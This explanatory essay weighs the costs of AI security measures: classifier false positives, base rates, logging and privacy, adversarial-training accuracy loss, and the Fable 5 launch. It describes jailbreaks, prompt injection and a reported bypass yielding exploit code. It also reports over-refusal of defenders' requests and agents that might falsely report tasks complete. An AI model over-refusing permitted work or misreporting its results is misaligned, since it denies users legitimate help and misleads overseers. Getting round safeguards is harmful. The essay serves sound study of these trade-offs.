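# The side effects of AI security measures: what filters, watermarks, rate limits and monitoring cost in accuracy, privacy and access

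## What the defences do and how their side effects are measured

Developers use AI security measures to protect an AI system from people who want to fool it, copy it, steal data from it or use it to cause harm. These measures include special training methods, filters on users' requests, hidden marks in generated text, limits on how much one account can ask, and stored records of past conversations. Most of them also affect legitimate users, whose requests the developer never meant to stop. For example, a filter against weapons questions blocks some chemistry students, and a log that helps a company trace a fraudster also contains everyone else's conversations.

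### What AI systems need protection from

Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classify attacks by the attacker's goal. In an evasion attack, someone alters an input slightly so that the model misreads it, for example by mistaking a stop sign for a speed limit sign. In a poisoning attack, someone adds records to the training data that damage the resulting model. Other attacks aim to learn about the training data. Membership inference, for instance, means working out from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data, which could reveal a patient's diagnosis if the data came from a study of a rare disease. An attacker who wants the model itself can approximate it by collecting its answers and training another model on them, a practice known as distillation.

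The newest type of attack is misuse, in which an ordinary user of a system such as a chatbot seeks help with something the developer has restricted. A prompt written to get around such restrictions is called a jailbreak. Systems that read web pages or email for a user have a related weakness, because a third party can plant instructions in what they read.

Vassilev and colleagues point out that nobody has proved the widely used learning algorithms secure, as cryptographers have done for some of their methods under stated conditions. Developers therefore adopt defences that seem to work and replace them when a new attack succeeds. They also tend to use several defences at once, so the same users experience the side effects of all of them.

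### Where each defence acts

Developers can intervene earliest by filtering the training data. They remove records that look poisoned, usually by searching for outliers, and may also remove material that would teach a model something dangerous. Removing dangerous material can make the model worse at general tasks and at recognising harmful content.

Other defences change the model. Adversarial training generates altered inputs as the model trains and includes them with their correct labels, so that the model resists similar inputs later. This takes much more computation and usually lowers accuracy on ordinary data. Differential privacy protects the people in the data by limiting how much any one person's record can change what the model learns. The common training method clips each record's influence and adds random noise. In its basic form, differential privacy guarantees that adding or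 removing one record changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, where ε is the privacy budget. A smaller ε means stronger privacy and more noise. Developers also train chatbots to refuse certain requests, or try to make them "unlearn" a subject afterwards.

Once the system is running, a safety classifier, which is a separate AI model, can score requests and answers for danger and block those that score too high. Some systems also paraphrase a request before the main model receives it, which may make the answer worse. The developer can add a watermark to the answer, which is a statistical signal that lets software recognise the content later.

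The remaining defences concern the person asking. Providers check identities, set rate limits (caps on how many requests an account may send in a given time) and withhold technical outputs that help attackers, such as the model's probabilities. Vassilev and colleagues warn that such restrictions can also limit good uses. If a provider keeps logs, it can also find misuse after the event and ban the account.

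How easy a side effect is to see depends on where the defence acts. Blocked requests leave a trace and can be counted. If adversarial training makes a model slightly less accurate, everyone gets slightly worse answers, and no user can tell which answers were affected. Logging reduces users' privacy even if they never see a refusal.

### Error rates and the threshold

Safety classifiers, watermark detectors and detectors of AI-written text mostly work the same way. The software scores each item and flags those above a threshold the operator sets. A false positive is a harmless item that the software flags, and a false negative is a harmful item that it misses.

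The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the detector flags. The detection rate, also called the true positive rate or recall, is the share of harmful items that it flags. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) writes the false positive rate as Pr(A | not I) and the false negative rate as Pr(not A | I), where A is an alarm and I is an intrusion. Each rate is a share of only one group, so neither shows how common harmful items are.

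In an invented example, a developer tests a classifier on 1,000 harmless prompts and 100 harmful ones. With the threshold at 0.5, it flags 95 of the harmful prompts and 20 of the harmless ones. Raising the threshold to 0.8 reduces the number of harmless prompts flagged to 2, but the classifier then catches only 80 of the harmful ones. Changing the threshold can't improve both figures. Improving both requires a score that separates the two groups more cleanly.

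Researchers plot this trade-off as a curve of detection rate against false positive rate across all possible thresholds, and often summarise it by the area under the curve. That area can mislead because it averages the detection rate over all false positive rates, including those no operator would accept. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) found that some jailbreak detectors with a large area under the curve still missed many attacks of a particular type at a strict threshold.

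Operators therefore tend to choose a false positive budget, run the detector on a sample of harmless prompts, and set the threshold so that only the budgeted share scores above it. With 200 prompts and a 5% budget, ten may exceed the threshold. But the sample may not resemble real traffic. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds this way on curated instructions, then tested the detectors on harmless prompts from real users. One detector, MTK, which examines the language model's internal activity, flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of them, depending on which of four chat models it guarded. Those were small open models, several generations old, so the size of the excess may differ in current commercial systems. The cause probably still applies, since real users write things that people compiling test sets do not think of.

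A threshold set from a small sample is unstable even when the traffic stays the same. *Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision--Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation* (2026) repeated the procedure on 20 random splits of one pool, using 200 examples to set the threshold and 800 to test it. For a nominal rate of 5%, the measured rates ranged from about 2.4% to 8.6%, which is roughly the spread expected from chance.

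For some classifiers, moving the decision threshold changes little because nearly all scores sit at the extremes. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), a safety classifier that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict put 99.8% of its scores at zero or one. When false positives were limited to 1%, it kept only about a tenth of its recall.

Operators can measure either rate only if they know the correct label for each item, and often they don't. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) measured the false positive rate by running two commercial AI-text detectors on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT existed, so practically every flag was a mistake. For the detector GPTZero, accepting less confident verdicts and counting "mixed" ones raised the false positive rate tenfold. The study could not measure the false negative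 rate because nobody knew which later applicants had used AI.

AI companies use a similar shortcut. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic set the thresholds of some of its classifiers so that they would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. This is a refusal rate, which can approximate the false positive rate only if nearly all of the conversations are harmless.

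### When harmful requests are rare

A low false positive rate can still produce many false positives. In a hypothetical example, a service receives 10 million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its classifier catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest, or about 50,000 harmless requests.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 1,000 | 9,999,000 | 10,000,000 |
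| Blocked | 990 | 49,995 | 50,985 |
| Let through | 10 | 9,949,005 | 9,949,015 |

About 98% of the blocks fall on legitimate users. A classifier that caught every harmful request would stop only ten more, which would barely change that share. The share depends mainly on the false positive rate, which would have to fall to about 0.01% for half of the blocks to be correct. That is the same as the base rate, the share of harmful requests in the traffic.

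People tend to ignore the base rate and look only at the small error rate, a mistake psychologists call the base-rate fallacy. Stefan Axelsson applied the point to computer intrusion detection in 2000. Erbacher (2022) revisits his work in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* and argues that the field still has no clear idea how low a "low" false alarm rate must be. Outside security, *HALLMARK* (2026) tested how well language models detect fabricated references and calculated that, if 2% of references are bad, about 24 of every 25 flags from GPT-5.1 are false alarms.

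The result depends heavily on what counts as harmful. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) puts malicious queries at roughly 8% of real chatbot traffic, a figure it takes from earlier studies and offers only as a rough proxy. If 8% of queries were harmful instead of one in 10,000, about 94% of the same hypothetical classifier's blocks would be correct. A filter for rudeness can therefore have the same error rates as a filter for nerve agents but very different effects, because rudeness is more common.

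The 98% matters to reviewers because it is the share of alerts that will waste their time. A legitimate user cares more about the chance that any given request will be blocked, which in the example is one in 200. If the errors were random, someone who sends 20 requests a day would be blocked about once every ten days. They presumably are not random, since a filter against biological weapons will block virologists more often than most other users.

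Whether so many false alarms are tolerable depends on what happens after something is flagged. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes software that looks for malicious commands on computers. Its developers got far more false positives than they expected, but preferred that to missing attacks because human analysts could sift the alerts, whereas a chatbot that refuses automatically has no analyst. Cunningham and colleagues describe a middle option in which a classifier that takes little compute screens everything and, without refusing anything itself, passes about 10% of the traffic to a more accurate one. In the worked example, this would raise the share of harmful requests from one in 10,000 overall to nearly one in 1,000 of those the second classifier sees. The gain is smaller than it looks, because the harmless requests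 that reach the second classifier are the ones that most resemble harmful ones.

### Four kinds of side effect

Lost utility, which includes blocked requests, is the easiest side effect to count. Utility is how well a system does its ordinary work, and the natural way to measure the loss is to compare accuracy, or tasks completed, with the defence on and off. For filters, this means counting the extra refusals. Anthropic's earlier paper, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), did this on 5,000 sampled conversations and found an increase of 0.38 percentage points. That is about 19 conversations, so the figure is rough. The paper also reported a 23.7% increase in computing costs. *TWGuard* (2026), a study of safety filters adapted to Taiwan, uses the false positive rate as its measure of utility because, in its developers' experience, false positives annoy users and raise maintenance costs.

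Defences can reduce privacy in two ways that need different measurements. The first is by making the model leak more information. *SoK* (Duddu, Szyller and Asokan, 2023) uses the term "unintended interaction" for cases where a defence against one risk changes exposure to another. Its standard example is adversarial training, which can make membership inference easier. To test for this, one runs a membership inference attack on the model with and without the defence. *AMULET* (Waheed, Duddu and Szyller, 2025), a software library for such comparisons, includes the attacker's true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate. This is more useful here than average accuracy because an attacker who is nearly certain about a few people does real harm even while guessing badly about everyone else. The second is through stored conversations, where the measures are simpler and include how many the provider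 keeps, how long it keeps them, and how many people can open them.

A defence can also become a target. Vassilev and colleagues note that the classifiers guarding a model can themselves be attacked and may fail on the same inputs as the model. They also cite attacks on unlearning methods that recover supposedly deleted data. The relevant measure is the success rate of attackers who know about the defence and have planned for it. Tests against older attacks overstate how well a defence works, and one research team got past 13 published defences by designing a new attack for each. Evaluations should also check for harms that were impossible before the defence was added, such as an outsider making a filter block innocent people.

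Unequal burdens are differences in any of these side effects between groups of users. A filter with an overall false positive rate of 0.5% may have a rate of 0.2% for most people and 5% for a few. Calculating error rates separately for each group reveals such differences. Researchers call it false positive parity when the groups' false positive rates match, and equalized odds when their detection rates match too. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) tested Meta's Llama Guard safety classifiers on requests for misinformation in many languages. One version, Llama-Guard-3-8B, flagged fewer than 10% of the prompts in Igbo, a Nigerian language, while rates in other languages often exceeded 30% to 50%. The classifier should have flagged all of these prompts, so the gap shows unequal protection. Measuring whether Igbo speakers also face more or fewer wrongful blocks would require repeating the test with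 harmless prompts. For identity checks, the comparable figure is the share of honest applicants in each group who fail the check or give up.

Vassilev and colleagues recommend measuring such properties together for every new defence and plotting the results against each other. This rules out some defences, because an alternative does better on one measure and no worse on any other. Each remaining defence gives up one property to gain another, for instance losing accuracy to gain resistance to attack. Measurement alone can't rank these, so the organisation that runs the system has to decide which loss it would rather accept.

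## Four views of the cost of security

People can agree on a filter's error rates and still disagree about whether to use it. Much of the argument in 2026 concerned Claude Fable 5, a model that the AI company Anthropic released on 9 June with unusually strict safety classifiers. Anthropic argued that it had to block some requests in order to release such a capable model at all. Security professionals and scientists objected that the blocks hindered their work while attackers used other tools. Some engineers, including several at Anthropic, see most of these side effects as a design problem that better systems can solve. Some academic researchers think all sides consider too few risks at once, because a defence can reduce one risk and increase another.

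### Blocking some harmless requests is the price of release

Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same underlying model but different safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a small number of trusted organisations. When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5 about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, a less capable Claude model answers instead, which is called a fallback. At launch this happened to almost all questions about biology. In its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic concedes that the safeguards were too broad and explains that it wanted to release the model safely as soon as it could.

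The defence of that choice depends on a comparison with delay. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) estimates that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. With a crude classifier, programmers and lawyers could use the model at once, while biologists got answers from the weaker model. On this reasoning even the biologists lost nothing, since a delay would also have left them with the weaker model.

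Anthropic adds that the wording of a biology request often does not reveal its purpose. Many requests are dual-use, with both protective and harmful uses. For example, scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and the developers of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, isolated toxic components of snake venom. Someone planning a weapon can present the work as research of this kind. Anthropic cites a US intelligence assessment as evidence that capable adversaries exist, including states. A request that looks harmless therefore still has a small chance of being harmful, and the company judged that misuse in biology could be catastrophic.

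A standard rule from decision theory shows how a small probability can justify a block. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, B the benefit lost when the filter blocks a harmless request, and H the harm done when it lets a harmful one through. Blocking has an expected cost of (1 − p)B, because it does damage only if the request was harmless. Allowing the request has an expected cost of pH. The provider should block when allowing costs more:

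pH > (1 − p)B, which rearranges to p > B/(B + H).

If a miss is 100,000 times as bad as a wrong block, the provider should block any request whose chance of being harmful is above 1/100,001, or about 0.001%, even though nearly everyone it blocks is innocent.

In the hypothetical service described earlier, one request in 10,000 was harmful. That is ten times the threshold, so the provider should block by default and answer only when the classifier's result is good evidence that a request is safer than average. About one in a million of the requests the classifier let through was harmful, which is low enough to answer them. About one in 50 of the requests it blocked was harmful, so 98% of its blocks were mistakes, but blocking those requests is still worthwhile as long as a miss is more than about 50 times as bad as a wrong block.

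Anthropic has not published values for B or H, and either would be hard to estimate. A fallback lowers B and H because it gives some help to both the legitimate user and the attacker.

The rule also treats p as known, but in practice a classifier estimates it, and attackers try to make the estimate too low. Anthropic responds with a safety margin, a band of probably harmless requests that it blocks on purpose to miss fewer harmful ones. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the margin for this model was much larger than in any earlier launch. The margin also stops minor jailbreaks.

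Suppose that all harmful requests score above 0.8 for danger, and that someone finds a trick that lowers any score by 0.2. If the classifier blocks at 0.7, a harmful request that would have scored 0.85 now scores 0.65 and gets through. If it blocks at 0.5, the trick lets through only requests that would have scored between 0.5 and 0.7, none of which is harmful. But the lower threshold also blocks those harmless requests when no one is using the trick. And it would not stop a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour.

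Anthropic classifies the best-known bypass of Fable 5 as minor. Researchers at Amazon got past the safeguards and had the model identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating an exploit. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until 1 July. It then gave the same tasks to other models and found that many could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit demonstration.

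This finding affects H, which should include only the harm that an answer adds. If 99% of the attackers a provider refuses would get equally good help from another model, H in the worked example falls from 100,000 times B to 1,000 times B, and the threshold rises to about 0.1%. The average request to the hypothetical service, at 0.01%, is then below the threshold, so the provider should answer by default and block only what the classifier flags. If every attacker could get the same help elsewhere, H would be zero and no block would be justified.

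Anthropic accepts this principle. Its draft scale for rating jailbreaks uses the example of Log4Shell, a serious software flaw. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have counted as severe. The same jailbreak would now score zero, because every scanner detects the flaw. Yet after the Amazon report, the company trained a new classifier to block the reported behaviour, and acknowledged that it would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. If other models would answer the requests the classifier is meant to stop, the harm in those requests can hardly justify the extra blocks. The extra blocks make more sense as a safety margin around worse requests, or as a way to satisfy a government that had just forced the model off the market.

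### The costs fall on defenders and scientists

Legitimate users can sometimes switch to another model too, which lowers B. Whether a block does any good therefore depends partly on whether attackers or legitimate users find it easier to switch, and security researchers argue that attackers do.

Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), a team at the AI company Scale AI, make this case most fully in *Defensive Refusal Bias*. They studied requests from students defending live computer systems against professional attackers in a US competition. Three models from 2024 refused or deflected about 12% of the requests. The team points out that attackers can choose an unrestricted model or retrain one to remove its restrictions. Defenders usually work in organisations that limit which tools they may use, so they depend on models that refuse.

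Defenders also can't avoid sounding like attackers, because someone removing malicious software has to ask how it works in much the same words as someone writing it. Explaining their purpose did not help the students, since the models refused more often when a request mentioned authorisation. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned to treat such claims as suspicious because attackers make them too.

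Their argument is strongest on the size of B. A wrong block during an intrusion can leave a system exposed, which is the kind of harm the filter is supposed to prevent. If one wrong block in 10,000 leads to a breach as harmful as a miss, B is at least H/10,000 and the threshold is at least 0.01%, about ten times the threshold in the first calculation. Campbell and colleagues expect autonomous security agents to make this worse. A person can rephrase a refused request, whereas an agent may fail without anyone noticing and report the task as complete.

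*AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) likens the effect of AI safety measures on defenders to a denial-of-service attack, which makes a system unavailable to the people who need it.

*100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (Stan, 2026) describes an open letter protesting the suspension of Fable 5, signed by roughly 100 security professionals, including Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook. They complained that the government had taken "the best models away from defenders" without a real risk to justify it. But the model they wanted back still had Anthropic's classifiers in place, so someone could sign the letter and also accept the case for a safety margin.

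Scientists have a similar complaint. Fortune (2026) quotes a critic of Fable 5's restrictions who argued that concentrating such capabilities slows scientific and technological progress. AI researchers were especially angry that the model gave them worse help with training large language models without telling them. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that Anthropic quickly relented and began notifying these users when it switched them to the weaker model. Notification makes a block less harmful, because users who know about it can look for help elsewhere.

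This view is weakest where it assumes that attackers have equally good tools. If defenders lost "the best models", the remaining ones are worse for attackers too. Anthropic maintains that in biology, Fable 5 could give a malicious actor capabilities unavailable elsewhere. The security researchers could be right about routine vulnerability finding, which many models can do, and Anthropic could still be right about advanced virology.

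### Better engineering can remove most of the cost

A provider can use the expected-cost rule to decide where to put the threshold, but engineers can also build a classifier that makes fewer mistakes of both kinds.

Cunningham and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, had the classifier evaluate each answer together with the request that led to it, since an answer can seem harmless out of context. To save computing power, they based the first check on internal activity that the main model already computes. The new system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for the classifiers of 2025, and resisted attacks better than any other version they tested. It used less than a fortieth of the computing power of an intermediate design, though that design had used about 50% more than its predecessor.

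Those classifiers covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A few months later, Fable 5 launched with much broader ones. Engineers had reduced errors within one subject, and Anthropic then widened the filtering because the new model could do more. If models keep improving, the number of wrong blocks may rise again and again, even though each classifier is better than the last.

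Anthropic's August revision is a more encouraging case. The company rewrote the rules defining what the biology classifier should block, asked a range of experts for comments, and retrained the classifier on new data. In Anthropic's own tests, this cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. The retrained classifier still blocked professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design. Even when a classifier interprets a request in these fields correctly, it may have no way to determine how the person will use the answer.

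More information about the user might help. Anthropic plans to give vetted researchers wider access, and Campbell and colleagues want systems to verify a user's authorisation instead of relying on a claim in the prompt. Scale's team therefore belongs to two camps, because they think current filters harm defenders but want to fix this with better filters.

Anthropic's August post also defends the broad launch filter as necessary, while reporting that two months later the company could avoid most of the resulting fallbacks with a better classifier. Both positions can hold if nobody could have built that classifier by June. But they justify a broad filter only as a temporary measure, so it matters how quickly the company narrows it.

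People make the same engineering argument about privacy. Signs of misuse may appear only when someone compares several conversations, which a provider can't do if it deletes each one immediately. For this reason, when Anthropic launched Fable 5, it began to require that all traffic to its most capable models be kept for 30 days. Many business customers preferred zero data retention, under which the provider keeps no prompts or answers after processing a request.

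OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) argues that customers can have both privacy and monitoring. It previews a system in which software searches for patterns across conversations and gives OpenAI's staff only the type and severity of a suspected problem. The customer holds either the content or the encryption keys to it. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasts this with Anthropic's position that retaining data is necessary for security.

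The contrast soon narrowed. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* offers businesses a similar arrangement, letting them store the records in their own cloud accounts and have their own staff review any alerts. Anthropic still holds that somebody has to store the data for a meaningful period, and OpenAI's design also relies on stored content. Both companies now propose to keep conversations but let the customer control who reads them. Most customers could not yet use either system when the companies described them.

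### A defence can move risk instead of removing it

The arguments so far weigh the misuse a defence prevents against the inconvenience or loss of privacy it causes directly. Duddu and colleagues argue that developers also need to account for the unintended interactions described earlier. To explain these interactions, they conjecture that a defence that changes how a model learns may also change how much it memorises about individual training records. If it memorises more, membership inference may become easier. They compare this conjecture with published experiments. They also stress that the effect can be favourable, since some defences reduce a second risk they were not designed to address.

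In *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023) extend the argument from the model to the filters around it. They use "side channel" to describe cases where an attacker can exploit such a filter to learn much more about private data than the model alone would reveal. This is usually possible because the filter's treatment of one item depends on another, hidden item, so its visible behaviour reveals something about the hidden one. For example, some companies use a filter to stop a model from repeating its training data word for word. Because the filter reacts to text from that data, its reactions can reveal what the data contained.

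Two privacy measures can also conflict. Developers often remove duplicates from training data, partly because models are more likely to memorise repeated text. But if a developer does this before training with differential privacy, one person's record may determine whether someone else's stays in the data, which can invalidate the privacy guarantee.

By the same reasoning, private monitoring might leak information about users. Debenedetti and colleagues show that when a filter combines information from different users to catch attacks spread across accounts, an outsider may be able to learn about other people's requests. OpenAI and Anthropic also want to look for patterns across conversations, and Anthropic wants to look across accounts too. Their systems may not leak in this way, since an attacker would need to observe how the monitoring reacts. But keeping the content from the provider's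 staff does not rule out such a leak, so someone would have to test the whole system.

Testing a defence against one risk at a time can mislead. Suppose evasion attacks cause an operator 10 units of harm a year and privacy attacks cause 2. A new defence reduces the harm from evasion to 4 units but raises the harm from privacy attacks to 7. In a test against evasion alone, the defence appears to remove 60% of the harm, but the total falls only from 12 units to 11. If the defence also causes more than 1 unit of harm by wrongly blocking legitimate requests, the operator would do better without it.

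Assessing every risk together is a demanding standard, however. Ten defences form 45 pairs, not counting larger combinations, and each pair may affect several risks. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to guarantee the privacy of a whole system. The attackers in their experiments generally knew which components the system used, and in some experiments could add records to the training data, advantages that not every real attacker has. An operator who waited for every combination to be checked would never deploy a defence, and would leave users exposed to attacks that a defence could have stopped.

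### Where the views disagree about the facts

Some of this disagreement is about values, such as how to weigh a rare catastrophe against many small losses. Much of the rest depends on facts that researchers could establish.

The case for a wide safety margin is strongest if the best models give attackers help that they can't get elsewhere. It is weaker if attackers can switch tools more easily than legitimate users, or if the people blocked by mistake are mainly those whose work prevents harm. To judge this, researchers would need to know whom the filters refuse and what those people do next, which an overall refusal rate doesn't measure.

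The view that better engineering can reduce these side effects depends on filters blocking fewer harmless requests without letting more harmful ones through. Those mistakes must also fall faster than developers add new subjects to block. For adversarial training, the view depends on the loss of accuracy coming from current methods or a shortage of data, because better design can't remove the loss if any model that resists attack must be less accurate. For monitoring, it depends on whether software can find misuse spread over many conversations when nobody at the provider can read them.

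Researchers who warn that defences move risk have shown that this can happen, but they have not yet shown how often it happens under the conditions real attackers face, or whether the new risk is usually large enough to cancel the benefit. The same uncertainty applies to identity checks, which Anthropic and others propose as a way to spare legitimate users from broad filters. If many of those users can't pass the checks or won't take them, the checks will exclude some of the people they are meant to help.

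## Must a model that resists attack be less accurate?

Defences built into a model can make it less accurate. Researchers have measured this loss most carefully in image classifiers, where they can count correct labels and define exactly what an attacker may change. Models that resist such changes, called robust models, have almost always been less accurate on ordinary images, but researchers disagree about whether this is unavoidable. Developers face a similar problem when they remove risky material from training data or restrict what an AI agent does with the documents it reads.

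### Training on worst-case inputs

During ordinary training, software adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce a loss, which measures how wrong the model's answers are. Adversarial training does the same, but with inputs that the software has altered to make the loss as large as possible:

minimise over θ the average of [ max L(x′, y; θ) over all x′ in B(x) ]

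Here θ stands for the parameters, L for the loss, x for an original input and y for its correct label. B(x) is the set of altered versions of x an attacker could produce. In many image experiments, it contains every version that changes each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, a difference people rarely notice.

The formula contains one optimization problem inside another. For each image, the software first searches for the most damaging alteration. It can't try them all, so it starts from a small random change, repeatedly moves the pixels in the direction that increases the loss, and pulls back any that exceed the limit. It then updates the parameters as in ordinary training, using the altered image with its correct label. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) uses Danskin's theorem to explain why this works. For smooth functions, a small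 update that reduces the loss on the worst-case images also reduces the worst-case loss, even though the worst case shifts as the model changes.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, calculate that a ten-step search makes each training update take nine times as much computation as usual. The developer does this extra computation during training, but any loss of accuracy affects users for as long as the model is in service.

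### An example in which the loss is unavoidable

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues found that adversarial training could improve ordinary accuracy when they had few training images, because the altered images served as extra data. With the full training set, it made the models less accurate. To explain this loss, they devised a simple task in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust.

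Each example in the task has a label, +1 or −1, which the classifier must predict from a list of numbers called features. One reliable feature equals the label with probability p and has the opposite sign otherwise. Each of the remaining, weak features is the label multiplied by a small number η, plus a lot of random noise.

Suppose p is 95% and there are 10,000 weak features with η = 0.03. Each weak feature has the correct sign only about 51% of the time, but averaging them cancels most of the noise, so the average has the correct sign more than 99% of the time. A classifier trained only for ordinary accuracy will rely mainly on the weak features, because the reliable feature is correct only 95% of the time.

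Suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to 2η, or 0.06. This makes little difference to the reliable feature, which is always 1 or −1. But it can move the average of the weak features from about 0.03 on the correct side of zero to about 0.03 on the wrong side. A classifier that uses only that average then gets less than 1% of examples right.

Combining both kinds of feature does not solve the problem. Tsipras and colleagues proved that if a classifier's ordinary accuracy is at least 1 − δ, its accuracy under this attack is at most

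δp/(1 − p).

With p = 0.95 and δ = 0.01, the limit is 0.01 × 0.95/0.05, or 19%.

Counting examples explains the limit. In 1,000 ordinary examples, the reliable feature is wrong in 50. A classifier with 99% accuracy makes at most 10 mistakes, so it must follow the weak features in at least 40 of those 50. That is at least 80% of the cases where the two kinds of evidence conflict. The attacker then reverses the weak features in all 1,000 examples. In 950 of them, the reliable feature is still correct, but the classifier can't tell that the weak features are now misleading. It still follows them at least 80% of the time, so it gets at most 190 of the 950 right. In the other 50, all the evidence points to the wrong answer. The classifier could get some of these right only by going against all its evidence, which would use up some of the 10 mistakes it is allowed on ordinary examples.

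More training data would not raise the limit, because the conflict between accuracy and robustness is in the task itself. But in this example, robustness reduces ordinary accuracy only slightly. A classifier that uses only the reliable feature is 95% accurate with or without an attack. Raising its ordinary accuracy to 99% would reduce its accuracy under attack to 19% at best. On this account, models are vulnerable because developers train them to gain the last few points of accuracy from evidence that an attacker can easily fake.

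### Choosing how much accuracy to give up

Developers can also choose a position between the two extremes. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, start by separating a model's errors under attack into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error.

The natural error is the share of inputs that the model gets wrong without any attack. The boundary error is the share that it gets right but that are close enough to the boundary between two labels for an attacker to push them across.

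Their training method, TRADES, has a term for each part. It minimises the average of

L(f(x), y) + β × max L(f(x), f(x′)),

where f(x) is the model's output for the original input and f(x′) its output for an altered one. The first term rewards correct answers. The second penalises the model for changing its answer when someone alters the input, whether or not the answer was correct. The developer sets β, and a larger value puts more weight on consistency.

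Zhang and colleagues trained the same network with different values of β on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as cats and trucks.

| β | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 0.2 | 89.6% | 37.7% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

As β increases, each point of accuracy gained under attack requires a larger loss of ordinary accuracy. Increasing β from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers ordinary accuracy by less than 2 points and raises accuracy under attack by 11. Increasing it from 3 to 5 lowers ordinary accuracy by about 2 points and raises accuracy under attack by only 1. On handwritten digits, ordinary accuracy fell by only a quarter of a point across the whole range of settings, probably because the task is easier. The loss therefore depends on the task as well as the method,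 and results for one collection of images are weak evidence about another.

### Whether real images resemble the example

If two classes touch, no method can make a model resist attack without losing some accuracy. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a line divided into narrow stripes that alternate between two labels. When an attacker can move any point by the width of a stripe, a classifier that labels every ordinary point correctly gets every point wrong under attack. A classifier that always gives the same answer is right half the time, with or without an attack.

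In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured how close real images of different classes are to each other. They defined the distance between two images as the largest difference in any single colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1. In CIFAR-10, the closest pair of training images with different labels was 0.212 apart. Attackers in standard experiments can change each value by only 0.031, so they can't move an image even halfway to the nearest image of another class. The same was true of handwritten digits, photographs of house numbers and a subset of the large photograph collection ImageNet, after the team removed a few duplicate or badly labelled images.

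They then proved that such separation makes a perfect classifier possible. Suppose that images of different classes are always at least 2r apart, and that an attacker moves a cat picture by less than r. The altered picture is still within r of a cat picture and more than r from every picture of another class. A classifier that picks the nearest class will therefore label both the altered picture and every ordinary picture correctly.

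The classes in the task that Tsipras and colleagues constructed are not separated in this way, because random noise can produce the same features under either label. Their limit applies only to an attacker strong enough to move a typical example of one class to the centre of the other. Yang and colleagues conclude that for images the trade-off comes from current training methods.

Their proof shows that a perfect classifier exists, but not that anyone can find it. To pick the nearest class, the classifier would need every possible picture of a cat, whereas a real model has to generalise from a limited sample. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) describes a family of tasks in which a fully robust classifier always exists and a simple algorithm can learn to label ordinary examples perfectly, but argues that learning a robust classifier can still take more data.

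Tsipras and colleagues also allow that a perfect classifier might exist for real images. But they argue that today's models may still owe part of their accuracy to features an attacker can manipulate. If so, robust training will remove that part. Both papers could therefore be right. Any model that developers can currently train would lose accuracy, but the loss would shrink as they learned to extract more from the reliable features.

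Results from Yang and colleagues support this reading. Their adversarially trained network labelled 99.8% of its CIFAR-10 training images correctly, but only 83.5% of new ones. With ordinary training, the figures were 100% and 93.8%. Under attack, the adversarially trained network's accuracy was about 93% on its training images and 44% on new ones, so much of its resistance to attack did not carry over to images it had not seen.

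If poor generalisation is the cause, better generalisation should improve both kinds of accuracy. The team tested this with dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training so that it doesn't rely too heavily on any one of them. On images of house numbers, dropout raised one TRADES network's ordinary accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and its accuracy under attack from 54.4% to 62.4%, so the original network can't have reached the limit of what was possible. On CIFAR-10, the same change raised them by only about 1 and 2 points respectively, and with plain adversarial training it slightly reduced accuracy under attack.

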